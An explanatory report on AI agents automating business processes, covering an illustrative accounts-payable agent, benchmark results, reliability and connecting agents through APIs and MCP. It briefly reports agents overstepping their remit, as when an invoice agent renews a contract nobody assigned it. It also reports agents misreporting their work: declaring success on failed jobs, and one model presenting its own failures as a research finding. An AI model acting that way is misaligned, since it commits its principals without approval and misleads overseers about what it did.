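# AI agents in business process automation: what they can do, and how to give them safe access to other software

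## What a business-process agent is and how it differs from earlier automation

A business-process agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other systems to reach a goal, such as paying a supplier's invoice. A language model, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on a very large amount of text to interpret and produce language. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers, an agent can also update a customer record, send an email or schedule a payment.

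Some definitions of AI agents are broader than others. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes them as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously, which would also fit a lot of older automation. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a stricter definition from a global bank, which counts a system as agentic if it works out its own sequence of actions and those actions change the state of other systems. Changing other systems raises the risk, because an agent's mistake can spread into records and later decisions.

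Companies have automated office work for decades. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) traces the history from workflow engines to robotic process automation (RPA). A workflow engine routes work between people and systems by following a process model. In RPA, a program operates other applications through their screens, as a person would. People set the steps in advance for both, whereas an agent's AI model chooses at least some of the steps as it works.

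### The parts of an agent

The model on its own produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and working environment. A tool is one operation the agent can call, such as "look up purchase order" or "schedule payment". The developer gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. According to *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model receives only that description and the tool's result, not the tool's code.

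Most tools give the agent access to another application. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A connector makes an application's operations available to the agent as tools, and many connectors now follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent can also operate an application through its screens instead of its API. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also lists memory and planning workflows among an agent's usual components.

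The most important kind of application is the system of record, whose data the company treats as authoritative. If an emailed invoice shows one bank account for a supplier and the finance system shows another, the company relies on the finance system's version until someone verifies a change. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, attributes one agent's high factual accuracy to its direct connection to such a system, which let it answer questions about invoice ageing or payment status.

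### An illustrative accounts-payable agent

In this invented example, a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month in a shared mailbox, or about 95 each working day. Its accounts-payable department checks and pays what the company owes. For each invoice, someone has to do what accountants call a three-way match, comparing the amount with the purchase order (the company's own record of what it agreed to buy) and with the receipt showing what arrived. The company gives this job to an agent with nine tools. The finance system is the system of record, and a separate payment service moves the money.

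| Tool | Where it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read message | Shared mailbox | Reads only |
| Look up supplier | Finance system | Reads only |
| Look up purchase order | Finance system | Reads only |
| Look up goods receipt | Finance system | Reads only |
| Check payment status | Payment service | Reads only |
| Record invoice | Finance system | Changes the company's books |
| Refer to clerk | Finance system | Opens a task for a person |
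| Email supplier | Shared mailbox | Sends a message outside the company |
| Schedule payment | Payment service | Commits money on a set date |

Commercial products already do part of this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox, extracts details from PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts an invoice in Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software. It handles at most 100 emails and 500 invoices a day. The invented company would just fit within those limits on an average day if each invoice came in its own email, but might exceed them at the end of the month. The overview lists purchase-order matching as unsupported, although Microsoft's release plan scheduled a public preview of three-way matching for January 2026. The illustrative agent can schedule the payment itself, whereas Payables Agent stops earlier in the process and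 never posts an invoice without a person's explicit approval, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

### The loop

An agent works in a loop: the model reads the current state, chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses again. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 40 office chairs at $210 each, $8,400 in all.

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and a notice that a message has arrived.
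2. The model replies with a request to use "read message". The harness runs the operation and returns the text of the invoice, which includes an order number.
3. The model requests "look up purchase order" with that number. The finance system shows an order for 40 chairs at $210.
4. The model requests "look up goods receipt". The warehouse has recorded 38 chairs.
5. The model now has to choose between several plausible actions. It could schedule $7,980 for the chairs that arrived, ask the supplier for a corrected invoice, or pass the case to a person. It requests "refer to clerk" and includes a note about the missing chairs.
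6. The harness confirms that the task exists. The model writes a closing summary and requests no further tool, which ends the loop.

According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request is structured data containing the tool's name, an identifier and the inputs, and the calling program must extract these and run the matching code. The program then sends the result back with the conversation so far, and repeats this for as long as the model's replies are marked "tool use". The loop can also end because the model has refused or reached a length limit, so the end of the loop does not mean that anyone has dealt with the invoice.

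This arrangement lets the company add checks. In Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own", so code that the company controls can inspect a payment request before acting on it. The exceptions are a few tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The company enables those tools and reads the results, but its code does not carry out each call.

### The same invoice with an employee, a script and an agent

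OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent might reach the same result on a routine invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the order and the supplier's record, and can notice something odd that no rule covers. Conventional software applies fixed checks quickly and in the same way every time. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

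They differ when a case falls outside the expected pattern. If two chairs are missing, an employee might ring the warehouse. A script that finds 38 chairs where it expected 40 puts the invoice in a queue for someone to check. An agent might search the mailbox for a second delivery note, write to the supplier or refer the case to someone, and it may not choose the same course each time.

RPA can also fail when the screen changes, even if the invoice is routine. *SHIELDA* (2025) notes that a bot replaying fixed steps can fail because a button has moved or a form field has a new name. An agent that reads the screen afresh should cope better. This claim is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a UiPath RPA bot with a screen-operating agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent found the right fields in a form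 whose layout kept changing, but its software froze before it could finish. The bot completed the same form in all ten runs because its developer had designed it to handle the changing layout. On a short invoice task, the bot succeeded in all ten runs, averaging 20 seconds, while the agent succeeded in six of ten, averaging 203 seconds. Ten runs are too few to settle which is more reliable. The agent had a clearer advantage in preparation time, which was about 15 minutes compared with four hours for the bot, though two of those hours were spent learning the software and correcting a developer's mistake.

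In a newer trial, RPA also did better on stable work. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had an RPA program and an agent fetch breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, twice, a week apart. The RPA program made the right decision 98.90% of the time and the agent 96.49%. The agent took about 13 times as long and cost about six times as much per report ($0.187 against $0.030). Its results also varied more, with five reports missed in the first round and none in the second. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model well behind the current best, so the accuracy gap may not last. The portal's layout did not change during the trial, so the trial could not test how well either system adapts. Even so, the result is a reason to use a script for invoices that always arrive in one format.

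A flexible agent can still miss what an attentive employee would notice. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent processing a $45,000 invoice under an outdated written procedure. Current policy required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000, but the old procedure let anything under $50,000 through. The supplier's record carried a flag requiring that review, and the purchase order showed procurement approval as pending. The agent retrieved both records but went ahead because it followed the procedure as literally as a script would have, and the procedure did not tell it to check the flag.

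Agents also struggle when other software gives an unclear reply. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 freely downloadable models on office and technical tasks, including invoice matching. In some runs, the first attempt to change something returned an ambiguous status, and the agent had to find out whether the change had taken effect. In 235 of 310 such runs, it neither successfully checked nor successfully retried. When the operation had failed, agents completed 14 of 180 runs, compared with 70 of 180 when they received a clear reply. The models varied widely (on the ordinary version of the tasks, two completed 22 of 24 and three completed none), so the averages are a poor guide to how the best ones perform. The accounts-payable agent would face the same problem if a payment service timed out. It could pay the supplier twice if it assumed the payment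 had failed, or not at all if it assumed the payment had gone through.

Many companies combine the methods. Established RPA and workflow platforms now include blocks that call an agent for one step, such as drafting a reply to a customer, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). Ali and colleagues found that most of the business deployments they observed were fixed workflows with some agentic steps, and they recommend the least autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. In the accounts-payable case, ordinary code could do the matching arithmetic and search for duplicates, while the model reads untidy invoices and handles the exceptions.

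### Access is not authorisation

The central difficulty in giving an agent access to business software is that a credential, such as a password or key, proves that a program may enter a system but does not specify which actions the company meant to authorise. Once a finance system accepts the credential, it allows everything the account's permissions cover. This is a fairly small problem for a script, because its developers specified its actions in advance. An employee's account may permit far more than the job requires, but the employee usually knows when to ask. An agent chooses its actions as it goes and can take any action its permissions allow.

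OpenAI illustrates the gap with an invoice agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the supplier is approved and the amount is under the payment limit, every technical check passes. But renewal means entering a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would probably have recognised a new commitment and asked, and conventional software would have stopped because it had no rule for renewals.

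A spending limit does not solve this, because the objection is to the payment's purpose, not its size. OpenAI's answer is to tie the agent's authority to its task and require approval for any new commitment through a step the agent does not control. Microsoft's Payables Agent takes a similar approach. Administrators set what the agent's own user account can see and modify, and a person must also approve certain actions, including creating a supplier. Any supplier record the agent creates stays blocked until someone unblocks it.

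How much damage the gap can cause depends on the agent's reach (everything it can access) and its blast radius (the harm it could still do within the enforced limits). The gap can also widen if the agent passes work to other agents, for example through the open standard Agent2Agent (A2A).

### Who operates what

A company can run an agent itself or use one that a provider runs. According to OpenAI, a company that runs its own agent operates the harness and the machines it runs on, and manages the credentials and access controls. The model usually still runs on the provider's servers, so the provider processes the invoices and other data that the harness sends to the model. If the provider runs the agent, it also operates the harness and is responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate.

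| Matter | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Provider | Provider |
| Running the harness | Company | Provider |
| Protecting stored credentials | Company | Provider, if its platform holds them |
| Deciding who may start the agent | Company | Company |
| Choosing the data and applications it may use | Company | Company |
| Deciding which actions need approval | Company | Company |

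Mixed arrangements, in which the provider and the customer each run part of the system, are fairly common. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a service in which the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails while Anthropic runs the loop. Customers can still keep the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent executes code and edits files, on their own infrastructure. OpenAI points out that a company remains responsible for the connectors it operates, even when a provider's agent calls them. Whoever runs the execution environment has to isolate the agent from other systems, because a harness does not do this by itself.

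The choice also determines who keeps the harness up to date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold at once, so engineers added a workaround to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not end tasks early in this way, and the workaround was no longer needed. A company with its own harness has to find and remove such outdated workarounds each time it changes models. Anthropic sells a managed harness, so it has an interest in the argument, but the maintenance work is real. A company that uses a provider's harness avoids this work but sees less of what happens inside it. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about the controls it operates.

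According to OpenAI, the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. If the accounts-payable agent pays the wrong supplier, the company that deployed it is responsible for the payment, whether the harness ran on its own servers or someone else's.

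## Choosing the work: what agents can complete in business software, and how reliably

A company is responsible for whatever its agent does, so it needs to know roughly how often the agent will fail before giving it a process to run. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, usually in simulated business software. In results published in 2026, the best agents fully completed from about a tenth to more than four-fifths of the tasks on different benchmarks. Much of that spread comes from how hard the tasks are and how strictly the testers grade them, so a score means little without a description of the test.

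### How CRM-Agent-Bench sets up and grades a task

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen models as agents on 555 tasks in customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a company's customer records and supports its sales and service work. The tasks cover nine areas of business, including retail, travel, payments and IT support. Banerjee, Lan and Cao work at Salesforce, which sells CRM software.

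Every task starts from a fresh set of invented records. A second language model plays the customer. It has a goal, receives only the messages the agent writes to it, and writes a reply to each one. The harness gives the agent only the tools for the part of the business that the latest message concerns, such as transfers or refunds. Each task has its own list of checks, which the agent never sees.

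| Check | What it requires | Tasks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent carries out the required operations | 529 |
| Inputs | It uses the right amounts, accounts and so on | 493 |
| Order | It carries out the operations in the right sequence | 164 |
| Reply | It tells the customer the right things | 402 |
| Final records | The stored data end up as they should | 180 |
| Prohibitions | It avoids forbidden operations and inputs, and leaves protected records alone | 165 |

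A task counts as done only if every check on its list passes. This measure is called strict success. A language model judges the replies, and ordinary code runs all the other checks.

One failure shows why the checks on stored data matter. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a customer's $15.50 PayPal payment, send a receipt, award 155 loyalty points and log the transaction. It did all four and told the customer the right number of points. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again. The checks on actions, inputs, order and reply all passed, but the check on stored data failed because the customer now had 310 points instead of 155.

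Only 200 of the 555 tasks check stored data, so a similar mistake could pass unnoticed in many of the others. If a supplier asked for proof of a payment, the accounts-payable agent could make the same error by paying again, although a well-designed payment tool would reject the second payment.

### What the agents completed

In the main round, strict success ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came first, and the top eight models were within three percentage points of one another. Claude Opus 5 completed five fewer tasks than Gemini and cost about 34 cents a task, compared with Gemini's 3 cents. A company choosing among the top models would learn more from their prices and their results on its own kind of work than from the overall ranking.

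The area of business made a bigger difference. Averaged over all sixteen models, strict success was 90.24% on onboarding tasks and 56.35% on customer support, where the best model reached 68.0%. Support was the weakest area for every model. It also had the most tools, 25, which may make it easier to choose the wrong one, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Three models each passed 70 of the 73 payment tasks (95.9%), but these were mostly short transfers and checkouts, which are simpler than handling a disputed invoice.

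The agents left work undone more often than they did something forbidden. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, they respected every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but passed all the checks in 66.8%. Across the whole benchmark, the agents gave a satisfactory reply but failed the task in 650 attempts. In 508 of these, they had skipped a required operation or had not repeated it enough times. If the accounts-payable agent failed in the same way, the company would find unrecorded invoices more often than payments to the wrong account.

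These results probably understate what agents can do now. Banerjee and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much a model works through a problem before acting. They also did not test the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 series.

### Whether the agent fails on the same cases each time

An agent that completes 85% of its tasks is far easier to use if it fails on much the same 15% each time than if its failures vary, because the company can learn which cases not to give it.

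Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times to find out which pattern they had. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.53% of tasks on average, and it passed 434 of the 555 tasks (78.20%) in all three rounds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected share passed in all three would be about 62.6% (0.8553³). The actual share was much higher, so the failures clustered on particular tasks.

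Gemini also failed mostly the same tasks in the last two rounds. It passed 480 tasks in each, and only 30 tasks had a different result the second time. If failures were independent, about 130 results would have changed. The published counts also imply that at least 30 tasks failed in all three rounds, compared with about two expected by chance.

Small changes in the conversation can still alter individual results. When the researchers replaced the model that played the customer, the average scores of six agents moved by less than two percentage points, but between 6.61% and 13.51% of the individual results changed. Some of those changes were ordinary variation between runs. A company testing an agent should therefore use reworded emails as well as repeats of the same ones.

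*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out largely at Microsoft, uses a harder benchmark called Thinkingbox. It has 507 tasks in retail, hotel and travel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. The agent has to follow a written policy of up to 3,684 words, and the simulated user gives some facts only if asked. The researchers ran each task 20 times.

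| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 passed about 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed fewer than one task every time, so there is a large group of tasks that it does dependably. Qwen3.8-27B was much less predictable. It passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, which would make for impressive demonstrations, but it passed only about one in nine consistently.

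Newer models are not always more reliable. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.31% on Thinkingbox, below the older GPT-5.4 at 65.36%. Results also varied by area, with Claude Opus 5 averaging 80.71% in retail and 49.95% in booking. On average, 79.9% of failures involved an agent that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In accounts payable, such an agent might find no purchase order under the number on an invoice and process the invoice anyway.

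### Longer jobs across several applications

In many business processes, the agent gets less help than in these two benchmarks. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on jobs that span several of 47 simulated applications in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR. The agent has to find the right operations among about 500 and cannot ask anyone questions. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for automating such jobs.

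In one example, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. The CRM system lists three companies with nearly the same name, and the customer's parent company has an unresolved complaint attached. A spreadsheet contains both old and new exchange rates, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. To pass, the agent must update the right deal and send the correct figures to two teams, without notifying three others.

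The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 9.9% of these jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% when OpenAI released it, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, which reposts the announcement from Zapier. Scores have since risen again. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* now gives these best results for each function:

| Function | Best strict success | Model |
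|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68.00% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68.00% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 65.00% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 58.97% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46.00% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| HR | 43.33% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The six scores average about 58%. No single model at a single setting achieved all six, so the best overall score must be somewhat lower. Progress since April has still been very fast, and a company that rejected a process then because agents could not do it has reason to test it again.

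Agents are weaker when they have to work through an application's screens. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one job, an expense claim, the agent has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and respond to a new email that changes the task partway through. In June 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs. With partial credit, it scored 54.8%.

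The agents could operate the screens well enough, but they failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

Newer models do better here too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. This appears to be the partial-credit score, so it should be compared with 54.8%, not 20.6%.

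Models' results also differ more on long jobs. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%.

### Why the scores differ so much

The grading rule alone can change a score a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses a version of AutomationBench that gives credit for each objective the agent achieves. Gemini 4 Neon achieved 94% of the objectives, and scored 79.3% once the testers took account of actions that broke the rules. Its strict scores on Zapier's leaderboard, which require passing every check, are lower still. We would expect this, because an agent with an independent 94% chance of passing each of six checks would pass all six only 69% of the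 time. The strict score is usually the relevant one for an invoice, because an agent that gets the supplier, amount and date right can still pay the wrong bank account.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Shepard and Salimans started from jobs that customers had found difficult to automate, and made them harder if models solved them too easily. Even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on a separate set of simple jobs with explicit instructions, compared with 1.5% on the main benchmark. Many routine business tasks probably fall between these two sets in difficulty.

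Salesforce's own benchmarks show the same effect. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier set of 97 CRM tasks, on which GPT-5.5 scored 91% overall and 92% in customer service. On the 555 tasks of CRM-Agent-Bench, it scored 81.26% overall and 60.0% in customer support. Both tests required every check to pass, so the larger and more varied task set probably explains much of the drop.

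How many jobs an agent completes also depends on the tools it is given. In the April tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of the AutomationBench jobs when it had to search for the right operations, and 14.3% when it received only the tools each job needed. A company can make the same improvement by giving its agent a short list of well-described tools. The accounts-payable agent has nine, so it doesn't have to search through hundreds.

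| Benchmark | How the agent works | Best strict success |
|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Receives a few relevant tools and can question the customer | 83.60% in the main round |
| Thinkingbox | Follows a long policy and can question the user | 66.50%, averaged over 20 attempts |
| AutomationBench | Finds the operations itself and cannot ask questions | 43% to 68%, depending on the function |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Operates applications through their screens | 20.6% in June 2026 |

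CRM-Agent-Bench has the set-up most similar to the illustrative company's, because its agents call a small number of tools and its tasks are fairly short. It is still only a rough guide, since none of its nine areas is accounts payable.

### Evidence from real work

A few organisations have tested agents on their own work. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They regard that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

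The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models had not met the employee standard either.

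Epoch does now partly automate one job in its daily work, making basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test. Basic charts are like routine invoices in that the task is clear and a person can quickly see whether the result is right.

There is little public data on how agents perform in everyday business use, especially data that includes their errors. The hospital trial by Schulz and colleagues comes fairly close to everyday use because its agent worked with real patients' reports, but it covered only one narrow task. Vendors' accounts of time saved would not provide the missing data unless they also included how many cases went wrong and who corrected them. For most companies, the best evidence will be a trial on their own past cases.

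### A procedure for choosing a process

A company can compare possible processes by working through four questions in order.

1. How many cases are there, and of what types? A process needs enough volume to repay the cost of setting up the agent and checking its work. Cases that never vary are better left to a script.
2. How will the company know that a result is right? The agent's own report is not enough. In the April tests of AutomationBench, three leading models had declared success in 72% to 91% of the jobs they failed. A good process has an independent check, such as a total that must agree with another record.
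3. What does an error cost? The company should consider the worst likely error as well as the typical one. A late invoice may cost a small fee, while a payment to a fraudster may cost the full amount.
4. Can the company undo the action, and for how long? A clerk can correct a draft at any time but cannot recall an email that a supplier has read.

For the accounts-payable agent, the volume is 2,000 invoices a month. The benchmark scores would imply the following numbers of failed cases.

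| Assumed success rate | Where the rate comes from | Failed cases per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64.32% | Lowest score on CRM-Agent-Bench | 714 |
| 66.50% | Best average on Thinkingbox | 670 |
| 83.60% | Best score on CRM-Agent-Bench | 328 |
| 95.9% | Best score on its payment tasks | 82 |
| 99% | A possible target for the company's own trial | 20 |

The company's results may differ from these figures, because its invoices may be easier or harder than the benchmark tasks. A failure could also be an unrecorded invoice or a poor email rather than a wrong payment. But even at the 95.9% rate, about four cases would fail every working day, so the company needs a way to find them.

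The time spent checking an agent's work can determine whether the agent is worth using. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to process an invoice by hand, or 200 hours a month for all 2,000 invoices. With the agent, the clerk checks every invoice and spends ten minutes correcting each of the 328 failures. If each check takes one minute, the total is about 88 hours. If it takes five minutes because the clerk has to look everything up again, the total is about 221 hours, which is more than processing every invoice by hand.

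The answers also differ between the steps of the process, so the company does not have to accept or reject the whole of it.

| Step | Independent check | Cost of an error | Can the company undo it? | Sensible start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and match it | Code compares it with the order and receipt | Low if someone notices | Yes, nothing has changed yet | Agent reads, code compares |
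| Record the invoice | Code compares the entry with the matched documents | Moderate | Yes, with a correcting entry | Agent |
| Email the supplier | A person has to read it | Usually moderate | No | Agent writes a draft |
| Schedule the payment | Code checks the amount, account and earlier payments | High | Usually only until the payment date | Clerk, until a trial supports more |

Before going further, the company should test the agent in a copy of the finance system, using past invoices whose correct outcomes it knows. If the agent handles 300 representative invoices without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, based on a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of cases). That could still mean up to 20 failures a month. Running each invoice three times would show whether failures repeat, but the 900 runs would not count as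 900 separate cases, because repeated attempts at one invoice are not independent.

The company should then sort the failures by type of invoice. If they are concentrated in a few types, as they were in CRM-Agent-Bench, it may be able to avoid many of them. Suppose the agent fails on 328 of 2,000 invoices, and credit notes make up a tenth of the invoices but 60% of the failures. Sending the 200 credit notes to a clerk would leave about 131 failures among the other 1,800, cutting the agent's failure rate from 16.4% to 7.3%. This works only if the company can recognise the difficult invoices before the agent starts on them. A credit note is easy to spot, but an invoice for goods that arrived damaged may look like any other.

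## Connecting the agent to other software

The company can connect the accounts-payable agent to its mailbox, finance system and payment service in three ways. It can have its developers write tools that call an application's API directly, use a connector that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or let the agent operate the application through its screens. The choice affects how much the agent can access and how easily the company will notice a failure.

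### Comparing the three routes

| | Direct API calls | MCP connector | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Operations that the company's developers turn into tools | Tools that the connector's publisher provides | Almost anything the account can open or click |
| How finely the company can limit it | By operation, and by value if the tool's code checks values | By tool, and by the permissions the credential supports | Mostly by the account's permissions |
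| How it breaks | A key expires, the API changes or the service fails | The same, or the publisher changes the tools | The layout changes, a pop-up appears or a page loads slowly |
| How the break shows | Usually an error code | An error message or a different list of tools | Often nothing, or a wrong entry that someone finds later |

Direct API calls take the most programming but give the company the most control. The payment company Stripe, for example, offers restricted keys that carry only the permissions a program needs. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* lists a code for each common failure, such as 401 for an invalid key and 403 for a key without the right permission. Developers can further limit what a tool does in their own code. The "schedule payment" tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the amount and bank account in the finance system, so that the model could not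 enter a different account.

An MCP connector saves most of that programming, but its publisher decides how broad each tool is. If one "update record" tool can change both an invoice's due date and a supplier's bank account, a company that sets permissions by tool name alone cannot allow the first change and block the second. Credentials can also be too broad. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools access to all their code repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private material into a public repository.

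Having the agent operate the screen is useful for an old application that has no API. The agent can do anything its account can do, so how tightly it can be limited depends on how finely the application divides up permissions. Failures are also harder to detect. If the agent clicks the wrong row in a list of suppliers, the application registers a valid click and reports no error. The company needs to check the result some other way, such as by comparing a daily export with the invoices.

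The illustrative company could sensibly give its agent a narrow, purpose-built API tool for payments, and MCP connectors for the mailbox and finance system if the vendors maintain good ones. The agent would need to operate an application through its screen only if the application offered no other way to connect.

### How MCP works

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and many other companies have since adopted it. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. That figure includes repeat downloads, so it does not measure how many people use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the connector directory for its Claude products.

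An MCP connection has a client and a server. The client is part of the agent's harness. The server is the connector, which carries out requests in the other application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the official specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The client requests the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and may leave out tools that the client's credential does not permit.
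2. The model chooses a tool from the list and supplies the inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server checks the inputs and the caller's permissions, carries out the operation and returns the result.
5. The harness passes the result to the model, and the agent's loop continues.

Here is a call to look up the purchase order for the 40 office chairs:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
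Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: look_up_purchase_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "look_up_purchase_order",
    "arguments": { "order_number": "PO-1042" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
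      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "invoice-agent", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "PO-1042: 40 office chairs at $210.00 each" }
    ],
    "isError": false
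  }
}
```

If the request names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the model probably cannot fix. If the finance system rejects an input, such as a date in the wrong format, the server returns a result that has "isError" set to true and explains the problem. The model can then correct the input and try again. Retrying works well for lookups, but a payment needs the protection against repeats described below.

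### The revision of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers published a release candidate for a new version in May 2026 and the final version on 28 July. The release-candidate post calls the new version the largest revision since the protocol's launch. Several of the changes are incompatible with earlier versions.

In the previous version, a client first opened a session, and the server could issue an ID that the client had to include in every later request. Those requests then had to go to the same copy of the server, unless the operator kept session data in shared storage. The new version has no protocol sessions. Each request includes the protocol version and client details, as in the example above, so any copy of the server can answer it. If one copy of the finance connector fails during the month-end rush, another can take the agent's next request.

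A connector can still keep track of work that takes several calls. It returns an identifier, such as a payment batch number, and the model includes that identifier in later calls.

#### Names that a gateway can read

The type of request and the name of the tool now also appear in the headers, the labelled lines above the main content. A gateway, which checks requests on their way to the software, can therefore permit "look up purchase order" and block "schedule payment" without reading the whole message. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request if its headers and content do not match. Without that rule, an attacker could name a harmless tool in the headers and request a payment in the content.

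The connector's developer can also choose inputs to copy into the request's headers. If "schedule payment" states its amount in whole cents, a gateway could read a value such as 840000 from the header and block the payment if it exceeds the company's limit. Bank account numbers should stay out of the headers, because every system that relays the request can read the headers.

The gateway must check the protocol version before it relies on a request's headers. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, warns that a client using the previous version could send headers that no server has compared with the content. A list of permitted tools is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because tool names can arrive encoded and a gateway that fails to decode one might not recognise a forbidden tool.

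#### Asking for input during a call

A server sometimes needs more information before it can finish a call. Suppose the agent tries to schedule the full $8,400 payment for the chairs, but the connector finds that only 38 have arrived. It can return a result marked "input_required" with a question, such as whether to pay $7,980 instead. The client shows the question to a clerk, then sends the original call again with a new ID and the clerk's answer. The release candidate used the marker "inputRequired", so code built from it may need updating.

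Previously, the server sent such questions over a connection that had to stay open. According to the release announcement, the database company Supabase could not easily support the questions because of this, but now plans to use them to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

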